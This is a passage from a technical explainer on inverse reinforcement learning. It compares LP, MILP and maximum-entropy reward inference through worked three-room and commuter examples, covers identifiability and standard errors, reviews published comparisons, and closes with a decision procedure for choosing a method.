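The policy can include a temperature τ, so that π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ), with a matching change in the second Bellman equation. A higher temperature makes choices more random. Doubling both the temperature and the rewards leaves the policy unchanged, so the two cannot be determined separately from the data. The usual convention is to set τ = 1, which measures rewards in units of the temperature.

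### Fitting the reward

The multipliers θ have to make the expected feature counts match the observed ones. The algorithm is a loop:

1. Start with any weights, for example zero.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equations for the current reward by applying them repeatedly until V settles, and compute the policy.
3. Compute the expected discounted feature counts of that policy from the recorded starting states.
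4. Add to the weights a small multiple of the observed counts minus the expected counts, and return to step 2 until the difference is close to zero.

The method raises a room's reward if the agent visited the room more often than the current policy would. This difference in visits is the gradient of the log-likelihood of the recordings, so matching feature counts and maximising likelihood lead to the same weights. Gleave and Toyer add that, with discounting, this likelihood weights the choice at step t by γ^t. They also note that, with random transitions, the equivalence is only approximate in a finite sample, because the observed transition frequencies differ from the transition probabilities.

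Whether the problem is convex depends on how one writes it. As a search over policies it generally is not. The dual problem is to minimise

g(θ) = max over π of [ H(π) + θ·(expected counts under π − observed counts) ]

If the reward is linear in its weights θ, the bracket is linear in θ for each fixed policy. A maximum of linear functions is convex, so the loop cannot get stuck in a local optimum. This guarantee no longer holds if the reward is a neural network or if the agents have different, unrecorded types. For the second case, *Faster estimation of dynamic discrete choice models using index invertibility* (2023) warns that the likelihood may have several peaks.

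If every state has its own reward, as in the three rooms, there is a convenient alternative. Any list of values V then corresponds to exactly one reward,

R(s) = V(s) − log Σ over a of exp(γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′))

and the log-likelihood of the choices is a concave function of V, even with random transitions. One can fit V first and compute the reward afterwards.

The loop as written needs a list of all states and known transition probabilities, and it solves a planning problem at every step. Later versions replace the exact calculations with sampling and neural networks. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, using a reward with 360 million parameters, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

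### The three rooms by maximum likelihood

Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of the recorded moves 1→2, 2→3 and 3→1. The two moves from a room share the same R, so their log-odds depend only on the values of the rooms they lead to:

log(p₁/(1 − p₁)) = 0.9 (V(2) − V(3))

log(p₂/(1 − p₂)) = 0.9 (V(3) − V(1))

log(p₃/(1 − p₃)) = 0.9 (V(1) − V(2))

The right-hand sides add up to zero, so the log-odds also add up to zero. The recorded moves therefore cannot all be more likely than not, just as they could not all be strictly optimal.

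The log-likelihood to maximise is 10 log p₁ + 10 log p₂ + 2 log p₃. Raising the log-odds in a room by a small amount h raises log p by (1 − p)h. Since the log-odds must keep their sum, any increase in one room has to come out of another, and at the maximum no such exchange helps. Hence n(1 − p) is equal in all rooms, where n is the number of recorded choices:

10(1 − p₁) = 10(1 − p₂) = 2(1 − p₃)

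So p₁ = p₂. Let o be the odds p₁/(1 − p₁). The odds in room 3 are then 1/o², and the condition becomes o³ − 4o² − 5 = 0, whose only positive solution is o = 4.27. The fitted probabilities are 0.81, 0.81 and 0.05.

The quantity n(1 − p) is the average number of times the fitted policy would make the unrecorded move, here 1.9 in each room. This is what makes the counts match. Of 10 departures from room 1, 8.1 go to room 2 on average, and 1.9 of the 2 departures from room 3 do as well. That makes 10 arrivals in room 2, as in the recordings. The other two rooms work out the same way. In fact, any policy with the same average number x of unrecorded moves in each room reproduces the arrivals, and the method selects the most random one:

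| Unrecorded moves per room, x | Probabilities of the recorded moves | Total entropy of the 22 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.50 | 7.89 |
| 1.9 | 0.81, 0.81, 0.05 | 10.12 |
| 2 | 0.80, 0.80, 0 | 10.01 |

In this example, the maximum log-likelihood is −10.12, the negative of the maximum entropy. With a reward of zero, the log-likelihood is −15.25, so the recordings are about 170 times less likely than under the reward that maximises the likelihood.

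Setting V(1) = 0 gives V(3) = 1.61 and V(2) = 3.23, and the formula for the reward then gives

R(1) = −3.12, R(2) = 1.57, R(3) = −1.34

Adding a constant to all three rewards changes nothing. An agent that optimised this reward without randomness would go 1→2, 2→3 and 3→2, which is the repaired policy from the mixed-integer program. The rewards are also in the same order as that program's. But the maximum-entropy fit does not require deciding which move was the mistake, and it gives that move a probability of 0.05 instead of a label.

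The likelihood above weights all choices equally. Discounted feature matching would weight the choices in rooms 2 and 3 by 0.9 and 0.81, which would change the probabilities slightly, to 0.84, 0.83 and 0.04.

There is at most one best fit, because the log-likelihood is strictly concave in the differences between values. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) proves strict concavity for choice models of this kind, given enough variation in the data. But a finite best fit may not exist. Nothing in the eight short episodes alone contradicts the moves 1→2 and 2→3, and multiplying a suitable reward by ever larger numbers brings the probabilities of those moves ever closer to 1. The likelihood keeps rising and the loop never settles. The same happens with the full data if rewards may depend on the move. In such cases an analyst has to bound or penalise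 the rewards, and the chosen bound or penalty determines how large the rewards are.

### What the choices identify

For an agent that never makes mistakes, the data yield only inequalities, which describe the cone of feasible rewards. An agent whose errors become rarer as they become more costly reveals more, because the frequency of an error shows what it costs. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much more. If rewards may depend on the action, a policy π with known temperature 1 is consistent with the rewards

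R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

for every function v, and with no others. Each v is the soft value function of the reward it produces. The terms in v are a shaping term. Along any path their discounted sum collapses to v at the starting state, so they shift the value of all policies equally.

The three rooms have six rewards for moves but only three independent probabilities, and the three values of v account for the difference. Choosing v = 0 gives the reward log π(a | s), which is higher for moves the agent makes more often. Even unlimited data would not rule out this reward. The shaping term does not affect behaviour while the environment stays the same, but it can once the transitions change, so an inferred reward may transfer badly.

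Cao and colleagues show that a second set of observations can remove the ambiguity. Suppose two agents have the same reward but different discount factors, or one agent acts in two environments. Each policy gives its own family of rewards, and only rewards in both families remain. They call the pair of problems value-distinguishing if the equation

w(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′), for all s and a

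holds only when w or w̃ is constant. In that case, the reward is unique up to a constant.

A second discount factor is enough in the three rooms. Comparing the two moves from each room shows that γw and γ̃w̃ can differ only by a constant c. By the equation, w − w̃ also equals c, so (γ − γ̃)w = c(1 − γ̃), and w is constant if the discount factors differ. In the extreme case γ̃ = 0, the agent ignores the future and chooses between moves by their immediate rewards alone, so its log-odds directly give the differences between those rewards.

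When the policies are estimated, the two problems must also differ enough. If the discount factors are 0.90 and 0.91, for example, small errors in the probabilities become large errors in the reward. Observations from several environments can help. In the analysis of *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the information from each environment adds up, so a direction in reward space stays undetermined only if every environment leaves it undetermined.

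A fixed, known planning horizon can serve the same purpose, because the agent's policy changes as the end approaches. A result of Cao and colleagues implies that seven steps are enough for the three rooms. The result applies because the agent can return to room 1 in either two or three steps, and these numbers have no common factor greater than 1. The analyst must know the reward at the end and see enough episodes to estimate a separate policy for each step.

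Making the reward depend only on the room can also remove the ambiguity, but, as with the other remedies, there may then be no reward that fits the observed policy. A room-only reward fits only if the log-odds equal γ times differences between values. If an agent circled with probability 0.9 in every room, its log-odds would add up to 6.6 instead of the required zero, so no room-only reward could produce that behaviour at any temperature.

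Cao and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, a room-only reward, if one exists, is unique up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. All three rooms are linked. On a chessboard where every move leads to a square of the other colour, squares are linked only to others of their own colour. One can add c to the reward of every white square and subtract c/γ from that of every black square without changing the agent's behaviour.

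Rawat and Rust describe an experiment that shows why separating the shaping term matters in practice. A method that only imitated a simulated four-legged ant failed completely when the experimenters disabled two of the ant's legs. A related method, adversarial IRL, learns the shaping term separately and recovered a reward that let the ant develop a new crawling gait. The proof that this separation works assumes deterministic transitions and rewards that depend only on the state.

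### The same model in economics

Economists derived these equations from different assumptions. In Rust's 1987 dynamic discrete choice model, an agent always takes the best action, but each action's reward includes a random shock that the agent sees before choosing but the analyst cannot see. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right, averaging over them gives the soft Bellman equations and the same choice probabilities.

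*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) proves that Rust's nested fixed point algorithm is equivalent to maximum causal entropy IRL when the reward is linear in its features. Both methods adjust the reward weights in an outer loop and solve the soft Bellman equations in an inner loop, and their gradients are the same.

The equivalence lets IRL use methods from economics that need less computation. The conditional choice probability method estimates the policy directly from observed frequencies and uses it to approximate the values, which avoids solving the soft Bellman equations for every new set of weights. Nested pseudo-likelihood repeats this with improved policies, usually for fewer than ten rounds, and converges to Rust's solution if the first estimate is close enough. With the three-room data, the analyst would first have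 to smooth the frequencies, because the method takes their logarithms and every unrecorded move has a frequency of zero.

The two fields interpret the same probabilities differently. In the IRL interpretation, going from room 3 to room 1 was probably a random mistake. In Rust's model, it was the best move on both occasions, for a reason missing from the recordings. No amount of choice data can distinguish the two interpretations, but the difference matters for advice, because preventing the move helps the agent if it was a mistake and harms the agent if there was a good reason for it.

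The Gumbel distribution is chosen for convenience, because it yields simple formulas. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) points out that an assumption of this kind is used twice, first to estimate the reward and then to predict behaviour in a changed environment.

### Standard errors for rewards

Because the model assigns a probability to the data, it can also measure how precisely the data determine the reward. The relevant quantity is the curvature of the log-likelihood at its maximum, the Fisher information. A sharp peak means that other rewards fit much worse, while a flat one means that many fit almost as well. Inverting the information matrix gives approximate variances. For the three rooms, this yields the following:

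| Difference | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(2) − R(1) | 4.68 | 1.77 | 1.22 to 8.14 |
| R(2) − R(3) | 2.91 | 1.61 | −0.25 to 6.07 |
| R(3) − R(1) | 1.77 | 0.92 | −0.04 to 3.58 |

The data support a higher reward for room 2 than for room 1, but the position of room 3 in the ranking is less certain. Every optimal solution of the mixed-integer program gave the same ranking, because the program finds the rewards that fit the data with the fewest mistakes and does not measure how easily chance could have produced the data. The intervals are rough, because the approximation behind them works best with large samples and there are only 22 choices.

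In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) extend such calculations to rewards without a simple formula. They observe that many questions do not require the reward itself. To compare two policies in the same environment, one can use log π(a | s) as a substitute reward, since the unknown shaping term adds the same amount to both values. With the fitted probabilities for the three rooms and an agent that starts in room 1, circling for ever has a value of −10.3 under the substitute reward, while going to room 2 and then back and forth between rooms 2 and 3 has a value of −1.4. The second policy is therefore better by 8.9 under every reward that produces these probabilities.

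van der Laan and colleagues construct estimates of such quantities with valid large-sample confidence intervals, even when flexible machine-learning methods estimate the policy and the transitions. They assume that the agent takes every action with a probability safely above zero. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers the reward itself, and bounds the error when one first estimates the policy and then rebuilds the reward from it.

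Differences in how consistently people judge add further uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) studies this for rewards learned from human comparisons of answers. Estimating people's consistency along with the reward adds a term to the variance of the reward estimate, so a calculation that treats everyone as equally consistent would overstate the estimate's precision.

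### Systematic mistakes

Under the maximum-entropy model, bad choices happen only by chance, and errors that lose a lot of reward are rare. A person who makes the same such error repeatedly violates both assumptions. The earlier agent, which likes room 3 best but has never noticed the door from room 1 to room 3, produces the same recordings, so the fitted reward is also the same and is highest for room 2. The standard error measures only the uncertainty from a limited sample, so with a hundred times as many episodes in the same proportions, the interval for R(2) − R(3) would shrink to between 2.6 and 3.2, although the true difference is negative.

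The agent's observed behaviour is more regular than the fitted model predicts. An agent that erred at random at the fitted rate would make 20 choices in rooms 1 and 2 without an unrecorded move only 1.5 per cent of the time. Comparing fitted probabilities with observed frequencies can reveal such a misfit, but cannot show whether the cause is an unnoticed door, a habit or a reward that depends on something other than the room.

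One way to address this is to model the source of the mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) does so for an agent that is still learning to act well. In one version, the agent's average loss compared with the best fixed behaviour shrinks to zero over time. In another, its policy gradually approaches the soft-optimal one. The paper proves guarantees for several ways of inferring the reward, and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. This approach helps with errors that fade as the agent gains experience, but not with errors that persist because the agent never discovers a door.

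Another reply is to estimate what the agent believes. Standard models assume that the agent knows the true transition probabilities, but the agent with the unnoticed door does not. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the reward was hardly in doubt, since a server wants to win. The researchers could therefore infer the servers' beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chances, and they attributed the servers' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. Likewise, an analyst who already knew that the agent in the three rooms preferred room 3 could conclude from its detours that it did not know about the door. But this approach requires knowing the reward, which IRL is supposed to infer.

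Another approach assumes that attention takes effort. The agent first decides how much to find out about its situation, then acts on an imperfect impression of it. Rawat and Rust cite work on inferring both the reward and the effort of attention from choices. This approach can explain why an agent overlooks details that matter little, but attention would have to take an implausible amount of effort for the agent to overlook a door to its favourite room. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of agents with limited rationality, or on distinguishing an inability to optimise from false beliefs.

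## Choosing between the three approaches

Few rewards explain every recorded choice, so each method must penalise the choices a reward leaves unexplained. The penalties differ most for choices that look much worse than the alternative under that reward, and on imperfect data this difference can determine which reward a method selects.

### How each method penalises a mistake

Let the gap be the action value of the observed choice minus that of its alternative, so that a negative gap means an apparent mistake. With one alternative and a margin ε, the penalties are:

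- MILP: 0 if the gap is at least ε and 1 if it is at most −ε. Gaps in between are not allowed.
- Slack LP: ε minus the gap, or 0 if that is negative.
- Maximum entropy: the negative logarithm of the choice's probability, which equals log(1 + e^(−gap)).

The same three penalties appear in classification as the zero-one, hinge and logistic losses. With ε = 1 they give:

| Gap | MILP | Slack LP | Maximum entropy |
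|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1.31 |
| −3 | 1 | 4 | 3.05 |
| −10 | 1 | 11 | 10.00 |

The maximum-entropy penalty is logarithmic in the probability of a choice, and that probability falls exponentially as the mistake grows. The penalty for a large mistake is therefore almost proportional to its size, much like the slack LP's. Of the three approaches, only the MILP caps the penalty for each mistake at 1.

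Suppose a commuter buys nine day tickets for the bus and one ten-day pass for the train. Ignore prices and discounting, and let x be how much better a day on the bus is than a day on the train. The gap is x for each day ticket and −10x for the pass. The MILP calls the pass a mistake, because that costs 1 and the opposite explanation costs 9, so it concludes that the commuter prefers the bus. The slack LP minimises

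9 max(0, 1 − x) + max(0, 1 + 10x)

and returns x = −0.1, so the commuter prefers the train. Maximum entropy gives x = −0.018, which is close to indifference but also on the side of the train. Both of these methods weigh the number of choices against the stakes, and both switch to the bus once there are more than ten day tickets. The MILP needs only two.

The right answer depends on how the commuter makes mistakes. If the mistake was pressing the wrong button on the ticket machine, it could have happened with any purchase, and the MILP correctly ignores how much it cost. But if people think harder about larger purchases, the pass is better evidence than any single day ticket.

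With maximum entropy, a rare large mistake can also distort the strength of an inferred preference. If someone buys 100 day tickets for the bus and one for the train, the inferred preference for the bus is x = 4.6. If the train ticket is a ten-day pass instead, x drops to 2.2. The MILP counts one mistake in both cases.

Frequent small mistakes cause more trouble for the MILP. An agent that is nearly indifferent in many states will often pick the slightly worse action, and the MILP gives each such choice the same weight as a serious mistake. It may then fail to match a few important choices in order to match a larger number of trivial ones. In maximum entropy, a near-tie adds about 0.69 to the loss whichever action the agent picks, so these choices have little influence on the rest of the fit.

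Maximum entropy is also the only one of the three that estimates the strength of a preference from how often each option is chosen. If an agent chooses A over B 60 times out of 100, the fitted gap between them is 0.41; at 99 times out of 100, it is 4.6. The slack LP, applied to each choice separately, gives a gap of exactly 1 in both cases, because the majority choices outweigh the minority until the gap reaches the margin.

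### Likely actions and optimal actions

A maximum-entropy model can predict that an agent will usually take a suboptimal action under the agent's own reward. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms. The left room has a reward of 1 and one exit, and the right room has a reward of 0 and ten exits. All exits lead to the same terminal state. With γ = 0.9, the discounted return for going left is 0.9 higher than for going right.

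The soft value of a room, however, is the logarithm of a sum over its exits, so the ten exits add log 10, or 2.30, to the value of the right room. The right room then has a value of 2.30 and the left room a value of 1, so the model predicts that the agent goes right 76 per cent of the time. The effect fades when rewards are large compared with the temperature. With a reward of 10 in the left room, the model predicts that the agent goes left 99.9 per cent of the time.

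Whether the extra value is real depends on why the agent's choices look random. In Rust's model, the agent sees a fresh random bonus at each exit and takes the best one, so ten exits are worth more than one. An agent that merely makes random mistakes gains nothing from extra exits. Rawat and Rust describe Bayesian IRL as treating random choice as optimisation error. It applies the exponential rule to the ordinary action values, so its most likely action is always optimal. In this example, it predicts that the agent goes left 71 per cent of the time.

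An analyst who wants to predict behaviour should therefore use the fitted probabilities, and one who wants to know what would be best for the agent should solve the MDP for the fitted reward. The analyst can also find the optimal action from the probabilities alone. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prove that planning with the substitute reward log π(a | s) gives a policy that is optimal under the true reward, provided the model of behaviour is correct. In the example, going left scores log 0.24 = −1.44, and the single exit adds nothing. Going right scores log 0.76 = −0.27, but choosing one exit out of ten then adds 0.9 × log 0.1 = −2.07. Left is ahead by 0.9, the true difference.

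### Feasible rewards and new environments

Lazzati and Metelli set out the rewards that are consistent with the same expert under three models of behaviour. If rewards may depend on the action, all three sets share the form already used for an optimal policy:

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − A(s, a)

Here V can take any values, and the models differ only in A. With a temperature of 1:

| Model of behaviour | A(s, a) |
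|---|---|
| Always optimal | 0 for the expert's action, any non-negative number for the others |
| Maximum causal entropy | −log π(a given s) |
| Exponential rule on ordinary action values | log of the highest probability in s divided by π(a given s) |

The two random models leave only V free, while the optimal model also leaves A partly free. Random behaviour is therefore more informative, but learning from it takes more data. The optimal model requires seeing the expert only once in each state, whereas maximum entropy requires estimating action probabilities, including small ones. Suppose the expert visits three rooms in every episode, the smallest action probability is 0.05, and the analyst wants 95 per cent confidence. Lazzati and Metelli's bounds then require 5 episodes under the optimal model, and about 1.2 million under maximum entropy to estimate every log-probability to within 0.1.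 These are worst-case guarantees, and far fewer episodes would normally be enough, but maximum entropy would still need more than the optimal model.

None of the models determines V, so it is unclear which feasible reward to use in a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli distinguish three responses. Many methods pick an arbitrary feasible reward and plan with it, which works if the choice is lucky. Planning for the worst feasible reward is safer, but it can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. The third response, which Lazzati and Metelli prefer, is to minimise the average loss over the feasible rewards. Since the value of a policy is linear in the reward, this is the same as planning with the average reward.

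The average reward depends on how one bounds the set of rewards. Limiting every reward to between −1 and 1 gives some policies a larger share of the set than others. Lazzati and Metelli instead bound the values and the gaps between actions, which gives all policies equal shares. With these bounds, in the states an optimal expert visits, the average reward is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other action. For maximum entropy, the average is log π(a | s).

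In tests on 10 × 10 grids, the new environment reversed the arrow actions, so that "left" moved the agent right. Planning with the average reward produced policies that largely repeated the expert's actions. For the optimal expert, this reward favours choosing the same arrow in the same cell, even though the arrow now moves the agent in the opposite direction. The average reward is a reasonable default for an analyst who has no other information, but planning with it is closer to imitating the expert than to pursuing the expert's goal. The simulations illustrate this behaviour but do not measure how much the expert would have lost by it.

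The average of two MILP solutions may not be a solution, because the two can belong to different policies, as happened with the three tied rewards for equal counts. An analyst should average only solutions that share a repaired policy, or report what each explanation predicts.

Rewards that depend only on the room give firmer predictions because they cannot favour pressing particular arrows. If room 2 is locked and the agent can stay where it is, every optimal MILP solution for the original recordings predicts that the agent settles in room 3. The maximum-entropy estimate predicts the same, although its 95 per cent interval for R(3) − R(1) just includes zero.

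### Large state spaces

Another weakness of the exact feasible set is that estimating it can take many observations of the expert, even when the reward depends on only one unknown number. *Reward Compatibility* shows this with a simple problem in which an expert makes one choice between two actions in each of n states. The first action has the same reward θ in every state, somewhere between −1 and 1, and the second has a reward of 0. If the expert always takes the first action, every θ from 0 to 1 is feasible, but if the expert takes the second action in just one state, only θ = 0 is feasible. An analyst who has not seen the expert in every state cannot tell these cases apart, so estimating the feasible set takes at least n observations. The same holds for experts whose loss lies in a known range.

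The proposed alternative is to score a reward by how much the expert loses under it compared with the best policy. If the n states are equally likely and the expert deviates in one, θ = 1 implies a loss of only 1/n, so with 10,000 states, overlooking the deviation hardly changes the score. The score also distinguishes between infeasible rewards. *Reward Compatibility* gives the example of an expert who eats a muffin when cake and soup are also available. If the reward for the cake is 1, a reward of either 0.99 or 0 for the muffin is infeasible, but the loss is 0.01 in the first case and 1 in the second.

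With this score, and with transitions that are linear in known features, the number of samples needed to learn the transitions depends on the number of features, not the number of states. The algorithm decides whether a proposed reward's loss is acceptable but does not search for rewards, so something else has to supply the candidates.

The minimum error count falls between the two. With one deviation in 10,000 states, the count is one under θ = 1, so the method does not reject the reward outright. But the count can't distinguish the two muffin rewards, because the expert's choice is a single mistake under both. Solving time is more likely to be the obstacle for the MILP in large state spaces.

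### Published comparisons

Searches of arXiv and the web found no published test of the MILP against both an LP and maximum entropy on the same data. Such a test may still exist, since the searches also missed Dong and Wang's paper. Dong and Wang's experiments had no baselines, and other papers that combine inverse reinforcement learning with MILPs, such as Kitaoka and Eto's, concern demonstrators who solve a MILP themselves. The evidence on the other methods is more substantial, though the comparisons are rarely well controlled.

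O'Briant (2024), in *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared Rust's nested fixed point algorithm with two early IRL methods on 5 × 5 grids, with 20 trials per setting. Projection IRL guesses a reward, solves the MDP, and adjusts the guess to bring the simulated feature counts closer to the recorded ones. The method O'Briant calls linear programming IRL is Ng and Russell's algorithm for recorded trajectories, not their program for a known policy. It also simulates behaviour under guessed rewards, but uses a small LP to raise the reward of features that the expert visits more often than the simulated agents do. This LP has no optimality constraints. It only limits each feature's reward to between −1 and 1 and applies an L1 penalty, so its solutions are always −1, 0 or 1. The program for a known policy can produce other values because it includes optimality constraints.

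O'Briant generated the data in two ways. With preference shocks, normally distributed noise is added to the value of each action, so the agent rarely chooses an action much worse than the best one. With wind, the agent takes the best action with probability 0.7 and otherwise picks one of the five actions at random, regardless of how much worse it is. The table gives the average estimates from 1,000 observations on a grid with three kinds of cell, whose true rewards are 1, 0.95 and −1.

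| Data | Method | Estimates | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference shocks | Nested fixed point | 0.99, 0.94, −1 | 55 |
| | Projection | 0.97, 0.93, −1 | 31 |
| | Trajectory-based LP | 0.95, 0.95, −1 | 122 |
| Wind | Nested fixed point | 1, −0.87, −0.81 | 82 |
| | Projection | 0.94, 0.58, −1 | 0.8 |
| | Trajectory-based LP | 1, 0.10, −1 | 6.5 |

The wind results matter most for choosing a method. The nested fixed point algorithm attributed the agent's mistakes to preference shocks (normal ones here, instead of the Gumbel shocks behind maximum entropy), when wind caused them. As a result, it ranked a cell worth 0.95 among the worst on the grid. More data did not help. The estimate was −0.77 with 100 observations and −0.87 with 1,000, and it varied little between trials. No method could have recovered 0.95 exactly, because a windblown agent heads for the best cell and stays there whatever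 this second-best cell is worth. But the nested fixed point error is more dangerous than projection IRL's, because projection IRL's estimates varied widely from trial to trial, so a user could at least see that they were unreliable.

O'Briant reports that projection IRL ran up to 27 times faster than nested fixed point, but that figure comes from the smallest data set with preference shocks, where projection took 2.06 seconds and nested fixed point took 55.2. At 1,000 observations, projection was less than twice as fast. With five kinds of cell, it lost its advantage, averaging between 27 and 385 seconds while nested fixed point averaged between 50 and 64. O'Briant recommends projection for problems with many parameters, but these times are evidence against this.

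An LP and a causal-entropy method appear side by side in Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*. The experts share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors. This makes the problem non-convex, so both versions fix the discount factors, solve for the reward, and then use Bayesian optimisation, which learns from earlier trials where to look next, to try better factors. On three small domains with three experts each, the average errors on new tasks were:

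| Method | Toy problem | Small or large reward | Cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.0 |
| Causal entropy | 0.21 | 0.040 | 0.0 |

The LP did better than the entropy version in one domain and about equally well in the others. This is weak evidence for the LP, because its theory assumes optimal experts and the entropy version's assumes random ones, so the two methods probably did not receive the same demonstrations. The results on identifying the discount factors are more useful. With three experts, only the true discount factors could reproduce the random policies exactly. With two experts in the toy problem, every pair of factors could, so a wrong discount factor can go unnoticed until the reward is used on new tasks, where about 40 per cent of the resulting rewards had errors above 0.5.

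Yao and colleagues' LP also contains a step that clarifies when counting needs integer variables. It finds the reward that leaves the fewest ties, using only continuous variables:

minimise Σ z(s, a) subject to gap(s, a) + z(s, a) ≥ 1, gap(s, a) ≥ 0 and z(s, a) ≥ 0

The rewards have no upper limit, so any positive gap can be scaled up to 1, and z is then 0 for every broken tie and 1 for every remaining one. An LP can count ties this way because feasible rewards can be added. If one reward breaks a tie in room 1 and another breaks a tie in room 2, their sum breaks both. An LP cannot, in general, count mistakes, because the sum of two rewards that each explain a different choice may leave one of those choices unexplained.

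### Hybrid methods

*Optimal Robust Maximum Entropy Behavioral Cloning* (Mikulis-Borsoi, 2026) combines the MILP's yes/no decisions with the maximum-entropy model of choice, but for imitation, where the goal is a policy rather than a reward. It uses a mixed-integer convex program to select which demonstrations to trust while fitting a maximum-entropy policy to them. In several simulated control tasks with clean and deliberately corrupted demonstrations, the approach was more robust in a number of settings. However, it was sensitive to a parameter that the user sets in advance, and it could fail when the bad demonstrations resembled one another. Any method that looks for outliers could plausibly have this second weakness, because bad demonstrations that are similar don't stand out as outliers.

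A similar program for rewards is easy to derive. Each recorded choice gets a 0/1 variable that determines whether the program keeps it, adding its maximum-entropy penalty, or discards it, adding a fixed penalty c. For the commuter with nine day tickets and one pass, keeping every choice gives a total penalty of 6.93. Discarding the pass adds c, but a large enough x then reduces the penalty for the day tickets to almost zero. The program therefore discards the pass if c is below 6.93. With a separate reward for each state, the log-likelihood is concave in V, so fixing the 0/1 variables leaves a convex problem and branch and bound still applies. The rewards must be bounded, since otherwise x would grow forever. This method is untested, and its answer depends on c.

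Integer variables may be unnecessary when the analyst knows which experts are suboptimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) combines one optimal expert with several worse ones, and assumes a known limit on how far each worse expert falls short of the optimal one in any state. Because all the policies are known, these limits are linear in the reward and can be constraints in a linear program.

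### The methods side by side

The table describes the exact versions, for n states and k actions.

| | LP | MILP | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | An action for every state, or recordings that lead only to observed states | Any recorded choices, with counts | Any recorded choices, with counts; many repetitions for precise results |
| Assumption about mistakes | None occur; the slack version charges by size | They are few, whatever they cost | They are random, and rarer the more they cost |
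| Output | A reward | A reward, a policy and a list of mistakes | A reward and a probability for every action |
| Uniqueness | A whole cone fits, and the objective picks one reward | The count is unique; the list and the reward may not be | Often unique up to a constant if rewards depend only on states |
| Optimality guarantee | Global optimum | Global optimum if the solver finishes, otherwise bounds | Global optimum if the reward is linear in its weights |
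| Uncertainty estimates | Range of feasible rewards | Range of rewards; rise in the count when a label changes | Standard errors, valid if the model is right |
| Computing cost | Low; about 2nk inequalities | NP-hard; nk binary variables | A planning problem for every update |

All three approaches, in the versions compared here, require known transition probabilities. For maximum entropy, each pass over the soft Bellman equations takes about n²k operations, according to Rawat and Rust, and more passes are needed as γ approaches 1. Its running time is still far more predictable than that of branch and bound.

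The LP and the MILP have no sampling theory of their own. One could draw new sets of episodes at random from the recorded ones and solve again, but this can be misleading. In the three rooms, almost every such set gives the same ranking of the rooms, because the agent always made the same choice in a given room.

### A decision procedure

1. Find out whether the data contain any mistakes. Require every recorded choice to beat its alternatives by ε and solve the LP. If it has a solution and the recorded actions lead only to observed states, there is no need for the other methods. If it has none, check first that the limits on the reward and any genuine ties are not to blame.
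2. If recorded actions lead to states without recorded choices, use the MILP or maximum entropy, because both also model the choices made there. With one or two such states, it is simpler to solve one LP for each possible action.
3. If there are mistakes, consider how they arise. Maximum entropy suits errors that become rarer as they become more costly. The MILP suits occasional slips that are as likely at high stakes as at low ones. If all that is known is a limit on the demonstrator's total loss, use the LP with a duality constraint.
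4. Consider what the result is for. A list of suspect choices, or a proof that no allowed reward explains all the behaviour, calls for the MILP. Predictions and error bars call for maximum entropy.
5. If the MILP is too slow, start it from the slack LP's solution and report its upper and lower bounds.
6. If the reward has to work in a new environment, collect choices from a second environment as well. No choice of method replaces them.

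### Checks for a wrong choice

After a maximum-entropy fit, the analyst can group the recorded choices by their fitted gap and check how often the agent took the worse action in each group. That share should fall as the gap grows. It can also stay level, as with O'Briant's windblown agent, which missed the best of its five actions 24 per cent of the time in every state. In that case the MILP may be the better model, or, if the rate of slips is known, the analyst can build it into the transition probabilities.

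A constant reward is another warning sign. If the three-room agent had made each of its moves ten times, maximum entropy would return equal rewards and predict a 50% chance of each option in every room. Choosing at random would produce those thirty moves about once in a billion times. The rewards come out equal because the agent's choices cancel out when rewards depend only on the room, not because the agent is indifferent.

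A user of the MILP can calculate how much value each listed mistake loses under the returned reward. A long list of mistakes that each lose little suggests that many actions were nearly equal in value, a case maximum entropy handles better. One mistake repeated many times suggests a false belief or missing information, which neither the MILP nor maximum entropy models.

All three methods can be compared by counting how many choices each one predicts in episodes left out of the fit, using the most likely action for maximum entropy and the optimal action for the other two. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* warns that when a MILP fits a decision tree, accuracy on the training data may not predict robustness. Similarly, a list of mistakes that is provably minimal is minimal only for the recordings used in the fit.

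A final check is to solve the MDP for each method's reward and calculate how much each policy loses under the other rewards. Large losses mean that the conclusion depends on the assumed kind of mistake. In the three rooms, the policies lose nothing because the rewards from the slack LP, the MILP and maximum entropy all have the same optimal policy.
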